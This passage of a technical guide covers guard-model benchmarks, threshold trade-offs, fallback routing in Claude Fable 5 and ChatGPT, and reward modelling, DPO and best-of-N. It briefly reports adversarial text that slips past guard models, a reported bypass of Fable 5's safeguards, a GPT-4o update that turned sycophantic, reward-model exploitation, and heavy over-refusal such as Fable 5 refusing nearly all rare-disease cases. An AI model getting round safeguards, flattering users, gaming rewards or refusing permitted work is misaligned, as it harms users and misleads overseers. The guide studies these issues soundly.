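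More computation helps with interacting rules. On a score that tolerates some wrong rules, GPT-5.5 did 5.5 points better at L1 and 14.5 points better at L2 with its highest reasoning effort than with a low one. On a sample of 900 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 named the exact set at L1 41.1% of the time inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work in steps, and 33.3% of the time without it. The general models date from 2026 and most of the guard models are older, so newer guard models may do better.

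### The exact set, or only yes or no

An exact-set score, like OpenAI's internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard, gives no credit for a list with even one mistake. If a model judges each of 20 rules with 97% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

The same arithmetic in reverse gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of about 96% per rule, both from its 54.0% on 16 rules and from its 35.3% on 29 rules. The longer list could therefore explain the whole drop from L0 to L1, without GPT-5.5 having any special trouble with exceptions. This estimate is rough because errors cluster in hard conversations, and because most of the rules that L1 adds are not violated, which may make them easier. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the estimate falls from 94% per rule to 87%, so the interacting rules seem to have caused that model difficulty.

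A deployed filter often doesn't need to identify the exact set of rules an answer breaks. If an answer breaks two rules that both require its removal, the guard model needs to find only one of them. The filter does need to identify the specific rule when different rules require different responses, as when the health service has to tell an ordinary dose violation from a possible overdose.

SafePyramid provides little evidence of how well guard models judge whether a conversation violates any rule. Its conversations violate five to seven rules on average, so a guard model that flagged every conversation would probably do well on that yes-or-no question.

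### Evidence from other tests

DynaBench, the test set that Hoover and colleagues published with their guard model DynaGuard, tests whether a guard model can tell if a chatbot broke any rule in a policy. It has 543 conversations, each with a policy of 1 to 91 rules. DynaGuard-8B reached an F1 score of 73.1%, GPT-4o mini 70.1%, and Llama Guard 3, whose categories are largely fixed, 13.1%. Because the verdict is only yes or no, a model gets full credit for a conversation even if it flags a rule the chatbot obeyed and misses the one it broke.

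Zhang and colleagues object that DynaBench's rules are often general constraints on a response, such as a ban on emojis, so the task is closer to following instructions than to applying a safety policy. DynaGuard's results on SafePyramid lend some support to this objection. Even with one rule at a time, it identified the exact set in only 6.5% of L0 cases, compared with 26.7% for FlexGuard, a guard model of the same size. But many operators need to enforce rules that have nothing to do with safety. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot offered by mistake.

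A guard model can also get a respectable F1 score while ignoring the policy. If half the cases are violations, a model that flags everything catches all of them and is right about half its flags, for an F1 of 67%. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed an image benchmark to expose this. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases, and almost every image is allowed in some cases and forbidden in others. A photograph of a naked body, for example, might be allowed under a medical policy but forbidden under a family one. Their Policy Shift Score is based on pairs of cases with the same image but opposite correct verdicts, and a model gets credit only if it judges both cases correctly.

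One guard model, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, had an F1 of 59.2% but a Policy Shift Score of 3.2%. It evidently recognized risky images, but its answers hardly depended on the policy. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5% on this paired measure, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which its developers had trained on such pairs, scored 72.1%. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 86.3% accurate under policies like those in its training but 69.9% accurate under new ones, where people reached 90%.

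Song and colleagues had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon, then used a fixed formula to turn the facts into a verdict. This makes the labels consistent, but it also prevents the benchmark from testing how a model handles a loosely worded policy. The benchmark covers only still images, and most of its policies are in English. The health service could adapt the method for text by testing its guard model on two answers that give the same dose, one written to a verified pharmacist and the other to a parent.

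Some violations appear only when several harmless steps add up. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by clicking and typing, might fill a shopping basket with permitted items and exceed the budget with the last one. Wen and colleagues built PolicyGuardBench to test this kind of case. It contains 59,997 pairs of a policy and a sequence of actions on websites, and 42.4% of the pairs are violations. Their small guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, judged 90.1% of cases correctly and took 22.5 milliseconds per case. Llama 3.3, a general 70-billion-parameter model, judged 90.5% correctly but took 305 milliseconds.

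Llama Guard 3 scored 42.5%, about what a model would get by calling every sequence a violation. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing and scored 57.5%. Differences near the top of the ranking mean less, since people agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89.8% of the time. Each policy contains a single constraint, so the benchmark can't test whether a model handles exceptions. The benchmark also describes actions in text, without the page layout. In a simulation where PolicyGuard-4B checked actions before an agent took them, the share of tasks completed without breaking policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. The agent still failed or broke a rule on most tasks, though some of that must be due to its limited ability.

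The rules in these benchmarks come from researchers or language models, but *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains over 1,000 rules in eight domains, extracted from more than 150 real documents. These include the EU AI Act, the rules of bar associations and the conduct guidelines of social media platforms. Language models then wrote over 100,000 examples, pairing violations with harmless texts on the same topic.

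None of the 19 guard models tested did well in every area. The 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian had an F1 of 90.4% on finance but 63.8% on computer code. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all 19 models was 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for misrepresenting one's identity. Many of these models have built-in categories, so a low score may mean that a model's list lacked the rule, not that the model misread it. Most of the documents are Western, so the results may not carry over to rules from elsewhere.

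Kang and colleagues also took examples that the five best models had caught and added text designed to mislead the guard model. On average, 19.8% of the altered examples got past WildGuard and 92.8% got past the 5-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian. The two models had similar scores in most domains before the attack, so an operator who compared only their ordinary accuracy would not have expected this difference.

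### When violations are rare

F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one score, although the two errors affect an operator differently. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore plots the share of unsafe content caught separately from the share of safe content allowed in its comparison of guard models, made in partnership with NVIDIA. On the messaging part of Poly-Guard, the guard models WildGuard and LLM Guard have nearly the same F1, at 76.0% and 76.8%, but WildGuard caught 85% of violations and LLM Guard caught 78%. Since half the examples are violations, these figures imply that WildGuard wrongly flagged about 39% of the harmless texts and LLM Guard about 25%.

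Violations usually make up a far smaller proportion of real traffic than of a benchmark, so more of a guard model's flags are wrong in real use. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 violate its policy, and its guard model detects 95% of violations with a false-positive rate of 1%. The model correctly flags 950 requests, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are right. On a benchmark with equal numbers of violations and harmless cases, 99% of the same model's flags would be right.

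The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate. A benchmark of 543 conversations is too small to measure a rate that low, because even if every conversation were harmless, it would produce only about 0.5 false flags on average. An operator has to estimate the rate from a large sample of its own harmless traffic.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. With invented but plausible figures for the same million requests:

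| System acts at | Detection | False-positive rate | Violations missed | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 4% | 10 | 39,960 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 83% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 150 more violations and flags 8,991 more harmless requests, or about 60 for each extra violation caught. The change is worth making if a missed violation is at least 60 times as bad as a false positive. Going down to 0.3 flags about 750 more harmless requests for each extra violation caught. The right setting depends on what happens to a flagged request. At 0.5, if the system refuses flagged requests, about 60 people go without an answer for each extra violation caught, but if it uses a fallback, they get a somewhat weaker answer.

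The guard models in Kang and colleagues' study seem to lean towards allowing content. On social media rules, 70.1% of their flags were right on average, but they caught only 47.9% of violations. Several of the commercial ones, like gpt-oss-safeguard, return no score to set a threshold on, so an operator can adjust them only by changing the policy text, if the model takes a policy as input. In policy D, the line "Unclear: treat as a violation" has much the same effect as a low threshold.

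A slower second check, such as the one OpenAI runs with Safety Reasoner, can remove many false positives. Suppose the slower model reviews the 10,940 flagged requests, confirming 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless requests. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 63% of the remaining flags are correct. The slower model runs on only about 1% of traffic. The gain will be smaller if both models make mistakes on the same requests.

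The health service also knows in advance where most violations will occur. Its strong model includes a dose in nine out of ten answers to dose questions, so 1,000 such answers contain about 900 violations. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard model in the table would miss 45 of them and wrongly flag one harmless answer. At 0.3, it would miss nine and wrongly flag four. The service should probably use the lower threshold for requests tagged as dose questions and a higher one for all other requests.

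## When a policy category decides which model answers

A false positive does less harm if the person still gets an answer. Policy D already relies on this. If the guard model removes every candidate, the health service falls back to the cautious model and checks that model's answer too.

A refusal gives the user no answer, though it may include a reason. In a rewrite, the original model still answers, and the system then edits the text, for example by deleting the dose from the strong model's first candidate answer. In a fallback, a different model, usually less capable or more cautious, writes its own answer from the start.

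Routing by difficulty can use the same software as routing by policy category, but it often sends a request to the opposite model. If someone asks how a mutation changes a virus's ability to infect cells, a weak model would answer badly. A router designed for quality therefore picks the strong model, while a policy fallback picks the weak one for the same reason.

The argument for doing this has three premises: the harm a dangerous request can do depends on how capable the answering model is, a weaker model adds little risk, and an innocent user is better off with a weaker answer than with none.

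Let *p* be the share of flagged requests that are dangerous. Let V_s and V_w be the value of the strong and the weak model's answer to an innocent user, and H_s and H_w the harm that each answer does in dangerous hands. Fallback is better than refusal if

(1 − *p*) × V_w > *p* × H_w

and better than letting the strong model answer if

*p* × (H_s − H_w) > (1 − *p*) × (V_s − V_w)

If 9% of flags are correct, as in the earlier example of rare violations, (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 10. Fallback is then better than refusal as long as the harm from the weak model answering a dangerous user is less than about 10 times the benefit of it answering an innocent one. For biological weapons, almost any real H_w would be too large, so the argument for fallback depends heavily on the weak model being unable to help.

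### Claude Fable 5, from launch to revision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, but it runs behind additional guard models, which Anthropic calls classifiers. When these flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looked like distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, answered instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs" and reported that it happened in under 5% of sessions.

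The handling of flagged requests depended on how people reached the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, Anthropic's own apps automatically switched to another model and named it. Through the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, a flagged request returned a refusal with a reason unless the developer had set up a fallback. A health service that used Fable 5 through the API with the default settings would therefore have received refusals to flagged requests.

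In the first version of the system card, Anthropic also announced a limit on help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026) copied the passage onto his blog before Anthropic replaced it. Fable 5 would keep answering such requests instead of passing them to another model, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, without telling the user, by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

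The plan drew immediate protest. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

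Anthropic backed down late on June 10 and apologized. From that week, flagged requests for this kind of help would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and so produce very few false positives. Making the safeguard visible gave up that advantage, and a spokesperson warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

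Some press accounts confuse the hidden limit with the fallbacks. Tech Jack Solutions claims that flagged requests went silently to Opus 4.8 before June 11, and Constellation Research implies that Anthropic started showing the cybersecurity switches only after the backlash. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) correctly confines the secrecy to AI development but describes the hidden limit as a switch to a less capable model. The passage that Willison copied contradicts all three accounts. It contrasts the hidden limit, under which Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model", with the visible measures for cybersecurity, biology and distillation. On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had already reported the handover to Opus 4.8.

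On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. Fable 5 came back with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also said it deliberately flags many requests that are probably harmless, to be more certain of catching the harmful ones. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, which has the effect of a low threshold.

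The margin was especially wide in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all queries at launch. When an Understanding AI writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system switched him to the weaker model. By the time his article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a broader revision on August 7. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate flagged content from allowed content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research (work that could serve good or harmful ends). The process took several weeks. With a guard model that reads its policy at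 run time, Anthropic could have tried the new wording at once, though the change would still have needed the same checks.

In Anthropic's own tests, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. That figure counts only fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes, or whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often than the old one did. Fable 5 can now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and can help clinicians more. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

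### Where flagged requests go now

Anthropic has since extended the scheme to other models. Two of its help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, give the following destinations:

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier model development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
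| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no fallback |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback, narrower safeguards | No fallback | Blocked, no fallback |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers a later version, lists the same fallback models for cybersecurity and biology. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage cybersecurity check on Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and the output. Cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5 than they were on Fable 5.

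Users can turn off automatic switching but not the classifiers. With switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to send it to a less capable model. With switching on, a flagged request moves the conversation to the less capable model, where it stays until the user switches back.

Verified users get different limits. Security teams can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and life-science organisations can apply to a similar program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to organisations vetted in this way. This resembles the pharmacist's exception in policy D, since permission comes from a check of who the user is.

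### Does the argument for fallback hold?

There is good evidence that some risks depend on the capability of the answering model. In Anthropic's tests of exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack), Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so the fallback did reduce the capability available to users. In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 couldn't replace the few specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon, but this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic made these assessments of its own product, partly from expert opinion, although outside specialists took part.

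Differences in capability mattered less in the dispute with the US government. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would therefore not have kept users from getting the same results. Anthropic replies that the requests fell within the safety margin, which protects against similar but more dangerous requests. That is a reasonable defence of the margin, but the margin also gives many people a weaker answer to a request that the strong model could have answered at no extra risk.

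Other risks fall as models improve. A weaker model is more likely to get a child's paracetamol dose wrong, so falling back to the health service's fast model could make the answer to a dose question more dangerous. The cautious model is the better choice for such questions.

A fallback model has to be too weak to help with the particular kind of harm, or have its own safeguards against it. Anthropic sends Fable 5's flagged biology requests to Opus 5 because it considers Opus 5 less capable of long research projects that could lead to new dangers. But Opus 5's own riskier cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, so Opus 5 would make little sense as Fable 5's fallback for cybersecurity. Opus 5.5 improved enough in biology that Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. As models improve, an operator can't simply use its second-best model as the fallback, and may have to keep an older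 one running instead.

Whether a weaker answer is better than none depends on how much weaker it is. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 through the API before the August revision. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, Fable 5 refused 17.4% and got 96.6% of the rest right. Opus 4.8 refused almost none and scored 95.0%. If Opus 4.8 had answered the refused questions with its usual accuracy, the two models together would have scored about 96%, while Fable 5 alone got 79.7% with refusals counted as errors. For an innocent user, a fallback to Opus 4.8 would have been almost as good as an answer from Fable 5 and much better than a refusal.

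On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of 1,122 cases. Opus 4.8 named the right disease first in 27.4% of them and included it among its ten suggestions in 56.8%. Those suggestions could help a specialist looking for ideas, but they are far from reliable. Okonkwo and colleagues found that no refused request had reached another model and took this to conflict with Anthropic's announcement. The finding is consistent with the system card, though, because the API doesn't fall back to another model by default.

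A weaker model's answer may be worse than a refusal if users don't know which model answered. A doctor who thinks a list from Opus 4.8 came from Fable 5 may trust it too much, whereas she would have looked elsewhere after a refusal. Another model's answer also has little legitimate use for someone trying to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which may be why Opus 5 blocks such requests outright.

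### ChatGPT's emotional conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some ChatGPT messages to another model because of their topic. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that on "sensitive and emotional topics" the system might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI had designed to handle such conversations with extra care. The system routed each message separately, and any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

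The receiving model here could be more capable than the one the user chose, so the argument from capability doesn't apply. OpenAI's concern was how a model might respond to someone in distress. The Decoder traces the problem to OpenAI's deliberate effort to make ChatGPT seem more human, which led some people to become emotionally attached to it. The debate intensified after an update in spring 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering and submissive that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update, but many users remained attached to GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold.

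Routing by topic only requires the guard model to detect that a conversation is emotional, which is easier than detecting sycophancy in an answer. But most emotional conversations involve no danger. OpenAI first announced the measure for moments of "acute distress", and Turley's description was much wider. One user's technical review, reported by The Decoder, found that harmless emotional and personal messages often went to a stricter model, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona. One user's tests can't establish how often this happened, but they fit Turley's description.

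Subscribers objected that they had paid to choose a model and that OpenAI had overruled them without asking. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the routing off and had no clear sign of when it happened. One subscriber wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow". Nield accepts that OpenAI has a duty to vulnerable users, especially young people, but compares the adults' experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on.

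OpenAI might not want to let users opt out of the routing, because someone who has come to depend on a model's uncritical warmth is likely to turn it off and may be the person OpenAI most wants to protect. That is a reason to treat the rule as a limit, but not to hide the switch between models, since OpenAI could have shown a notice without offering a way to refuse.

A wrong flag affects fewer answers under the message-by-message design than under Anthropic's. If a guard model wrongly flags only the second message in a conversation of ten, ChatGPT's system changes one answer. In Claude, the remaining nine answers all come from the weaker model unless the user switches back. But the message-by-message design can also change the tone from one reply to the next, which an upset user may find unsettling.

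It is unclear how much of this arrangement remains. When OpenAI rolled back its router in December 2025, it also ended safety routing to reasoning models for some users. Two months later, it removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the dispute, from ChatGPT.

### Disclosure, testing and access for experts

Anthropic's notices largely resolve the complaint that users don't know which model they are talking to. OpenAI's original reply was weaker, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it. The operator also needs to know which model answered. If the health service stores a thumbs-down without recording that the cautious model wrote the answer, the vote will count against the strong model.

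Lambert objected to the hidden limit, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Anthropic argued that a hidden limit can be narrower, which has some force for the many users a narrow classifier would not flag. For those it does flag, secrecy is worse than either a refusal or a fallback, because a researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for the fault in her own work.

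Fallback also makes test results harder to interpret. Fable 5 scores 79.7% on MedQA if the tester counts refusals as errors, 96.6% if the tester leaves them out, and about 96% if Opus 4.8 answers those questions instead. A tester who repeats the experiment after August may get a different result, even if the underlying model hasn't changed, because Anthropic has retrained the classifier.

Anthropic responds by stating which configuration it tested. Its system card reports some results for Mythos 5 without the additional safeguards and others for Fable 5 with them, and its benchmark table for Fable 5.2 shows scores with safeguards on unless noted otherwise. This helps readers understand Anthropic's figures, but outside testers can't keep the classifier fixed. They can at least record the date, the fallback setting, every refusal and the model named in each response, as Okonkwo and colleagues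 did for refusals and model names.

Legitimate experts have the strongest complaint, because their requests look most like the dangerous ones. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average, and the rate can be much higher for some users. If life scientists accounted for 2% of sessions, and 90% of their sessions involved a fallback compared with 3% of everyone else's, the overall rate would still be only 4.7%. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that life-science research tasks were "currently blocked in our most capable model", although the company considers such research one of the best uses of AI.

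Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, including biology requests. It says the charge discourages coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges. If the classifier wrongly flags a biologist's request, the biologist may still have to pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

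The verification programs are Anthropic's main answer to the experts, and they follow from the argument for fallback. If the company knows that a user is legitimate, *p* is much lower for that user, and the strong model's better answer is worth more than the small reduction in risk from fallback. But verification takes time and favours people who belong to an institution. The Life Sciences Verification Program admits organisations, so an independent researcher or a student with a good reason to ask about toxicology may still get only Opus 5's answer.

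## Turning human comparisons into a score

After the guard model removes the forbidden answers to the parent's fever question, the health service shows the remaining answer with the highest preference score. The score is based on people's earlier actions, and only some of those people were trying to judge an answer.

### What each kind of preference data records

| Kind | What the service observes | What it has to infer |
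|---|---|---|
| Vote between two answers | Which answer to the same request someone picked | How big the difference was, and whether either answer was any good |
| Rating | A number for one answer | What a 4 means to this person, since some people give everything a 5 |
| Thumbs up or down | One verdict, from the few who click | The reason, and what everyone else thought |
| Edit | The answer and the person's changed version | Which changes corrected a fault |
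| Retry | A second request for the same thing | Whether the first answer was bad, or the person wanted something the policy forbids |
| Switching model | The model someone left and the one they chose | Which answer prompted the switch, and whether quality, speed or price was the reason |

Votes are the easiest to use because the same person sees both answers to the same request. A generous rater might give a pair of answers 5 and 4 stars and a strict one 3 and 2, but both would cast the same vote. An operator can turn some of the other data into votes, for example by assuming that an edited answer beats the original. That assumption is sometimes wrong, as when someone edits a draft letter only to add her address.

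### From votes to scores

The usual way to get from votes to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength *w* and assumes that answer *a* beats answer *b* with probability w_a / (w_a + w_b). If the strength is written as exp(*s*), where *s* is the score, dividing the top and bottom by exp(s_a) gives

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

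If two answers have equal scores, 50% of people would prefer each one. With a gap of 1, about 73% would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, about 88% would. In the health service's first example, the two remaining candidates scored 0.7 and 0.6. If those scores are on this scale, only about 52% of people would prefer the answer that the parent saw.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A Bradley–Terry score therefore can't show whether an answer is good, only how it compares with others. The formula can't represent the verdict "both bad", which RouteJudge lets users give.

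Suppose the health service has three allowed answers to the fever question. Answer A refers the parent to the leaflet and explains when to wake the child, B is a shorter version, and C only tells her to ask a pharmacist. Of 100 people who compare A with B, 73 choose A. Of 100 who compare B with C, 73 choose B. If B's score is set at 0, A gets 1 and C gets −1. The model predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

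Another 100 people then do compare them, and only 80 choose A. No set of three scores matches all three results exactly, so the operator looks for the scores that make the votes as a whole most probable. This is the same as minimizing the sum, over all votes, of

log(1 + exp(s_loser − s_winner))

The best-fitting scores are about 0.82 for A, 0 for B and −0.82 for C. With these scores, the predicted win rates are 69% for A over B, 69% for B over C, and 84% for A over C. Each answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. For example, A's predicted total is 69 + 84 = 153, and its actual total is 73 + 80 = 153.

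During fitting, surprising votes have more influence. Each vote raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the predicted probability of the opposite result. If one side has a 73% predicted chance of winning, the adjustment is proportional to 0.27 if it wins and 0.73 if it loses.

No set of scores can reproduce some patterns of votes, such as when most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An even split is also ambiguous. Everyone may be indifferent between A and B, or half may strongly want detail and the other half brevity, but A and B get equal scores either way.

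### Reward models

The three fitted scores don't tell us how to score a fourth answer. A reward model can score new answers because it computes the score from the text. To build one, a developer typically takes a language model, replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the same sum over a large set of votes. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard based on votes, built one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and over five million pairs of answers, according to *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

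The choice of starting model can matter more than the choice of votes. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several combinations of starting model and votes. On mathematics, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed those built on Llama models ten times as large, whichever votes they used. A reward model probably can't reliably reward correct medical advice if its starting model has little medical knowledge.

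### Training on the score and selecting by it

If a developer trained a model only to maximize reward, it could drift a long way from sensible writing in search of high scores. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it, training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

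The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. A larger β weakens the penalty.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires reward − (1/β) × log(new/old) to be the same for every answer to a request. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

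Suppose the strong model currently writes A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. If the fitted scores are the rewards and β is 1, training would ideally change these shares to 46%, 31% and 23%. If β is 3, A's share would rise to 87%. An answer that the starting model never writes stays at zero, however much people would like it. Many papers use β for the size of the penalty, which is the inverse of β here, so Malik and colleagues' penalty of 0.05 corresponds to a β of 20.

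Best-of-N selection does not change the model. With N = 3 and the original shares, the service shows A if at least one of the three candidates is A, which happens 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). It shows C only if all three candidates are C, which happens 12.5% of the time. In this example, choosing from three candidates has about the same effect as training with β at 1, but the operator pays to generate all three on every request.

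*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the KL divergence that best-of-N produces as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 5.0 for 405, so each further step away from the model's usual answers takes more extra candidates than the last. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

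The scale of the scores matters only in training, where doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Best-of-N still picks the same candidate when the scores are doubled.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same trained model without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the new probability in reverse. If training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, the rewards can be worked out from the probabilities:

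reward = (1/β) × log(new/old) + a constant for the request

Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so the constant drops out. The probability that *a* beats *b* becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(1/β) × [log(new_a/old_a) − log(new_b/old_b)]))

Every term is a probability that the language model itself can compute. The developer adjusts the model until this expression fits the votes. This raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other answer, compared with the starting model. In the example with β at 1, A's probability rose by a factor of 2.324 and B's by a factor of 1.027. The logarithms of these factors differ by 0.82, which matches the gap calculated from the votes.

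The two routes can lead to similar results. Malik and colleagues started with a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO raised its average to 60.3. They then trained the same starting model against 17 reward models using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The best run did slightly better than DPO, and most runs with reasonably good reward models came close to it. Results fell sharply when the reward model started from a different version of Llama than the model being trained, even though both versions came from the same base model.

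A DPO-trained model can also score an answer, using the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that these scores tend to generalize worse than those of a dedicated reward model, especially on text unlike the training data. An operator comparing answers from several models is therefore probably better off with a dedicated reward model.

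### Candidates from different models

Candidate answers usually have a similar style and length when they come from one model, but not when they come from a pool of models, and these differences can affect the score. Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.3 for every 100 extra words, whatever they contain. If the strong model writes 300 words and the cautious one 120, the strong model gets a bonus of 0.54 on every request. That raises its predicted chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 63%, and the cautious model will lose many comparisons in which its advice was better.

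The reward model was trained on votes on older models' answers, so its scores for a new model may also be unreliable if that model often uses tables or long lists of caveats that were rare in those answers. The operator can collect votes on the new model's answers before relying on these scores.

Public leaderboards fit Bradley–Terry with one score per model rather than one per answer. A gap of 1 between two models means the higher-scoring one wins about 73% of votes over the leaderboard's whole mix of questions. These scores can be a poor guide to any one request. For example, GPT-5.5 ranked 4th for mathematics and 29th for coding on the Arena leaderboards that Li and colleagues used.

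The best model can vary a lot from request to request. In *LLM-Blender*, a paper on an early system for choosing among models' answers, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) ran 11 open models on the same instructions and had ChatGPT compare their answers. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of instructions. Koala, with an average rank of 6.76, still matched or beat each of the two top models about 40% of the time.

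Most reward models score one answer at a time. Jiang and colleagues thought this too coarse for answers of similar quality, so their ranker takes the request with two candidate answers and estimates which is better. Eleven candidates make 55 pairs, and the ranker compares each pair in both orders because the order can affect the result. It then adds up each candidate's margins. A version that needs less computation compares the current best candidate with each remaining one in turn, which takes only ten pairs. A second model merges the top three answers into a new one.

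ChatGPT judged the results. The best single model had an average rank of 3.90, the ranker's choices 3.20, and the merged answers 3.01. The best ranker that scored each answer alone had an average rank of 3.50. The study used no human votes. The ranker learned from a measure of similarity to a reference answer, and Jiang and colleagues couldn't afford a large human evaluation. The models are long out of date, although pairwise ranking and merging remain in use.

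A more recent system, LLM-PeerReview, uses the pool's own models as judges. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had four small open models answer each question and then score all four answers, including their own. Each judge sees three answers at a time, in forward and reverse order, which reduces its bias towards particular positions. Each judge gives every answer six scores, and the system shows the answer with the highest average.

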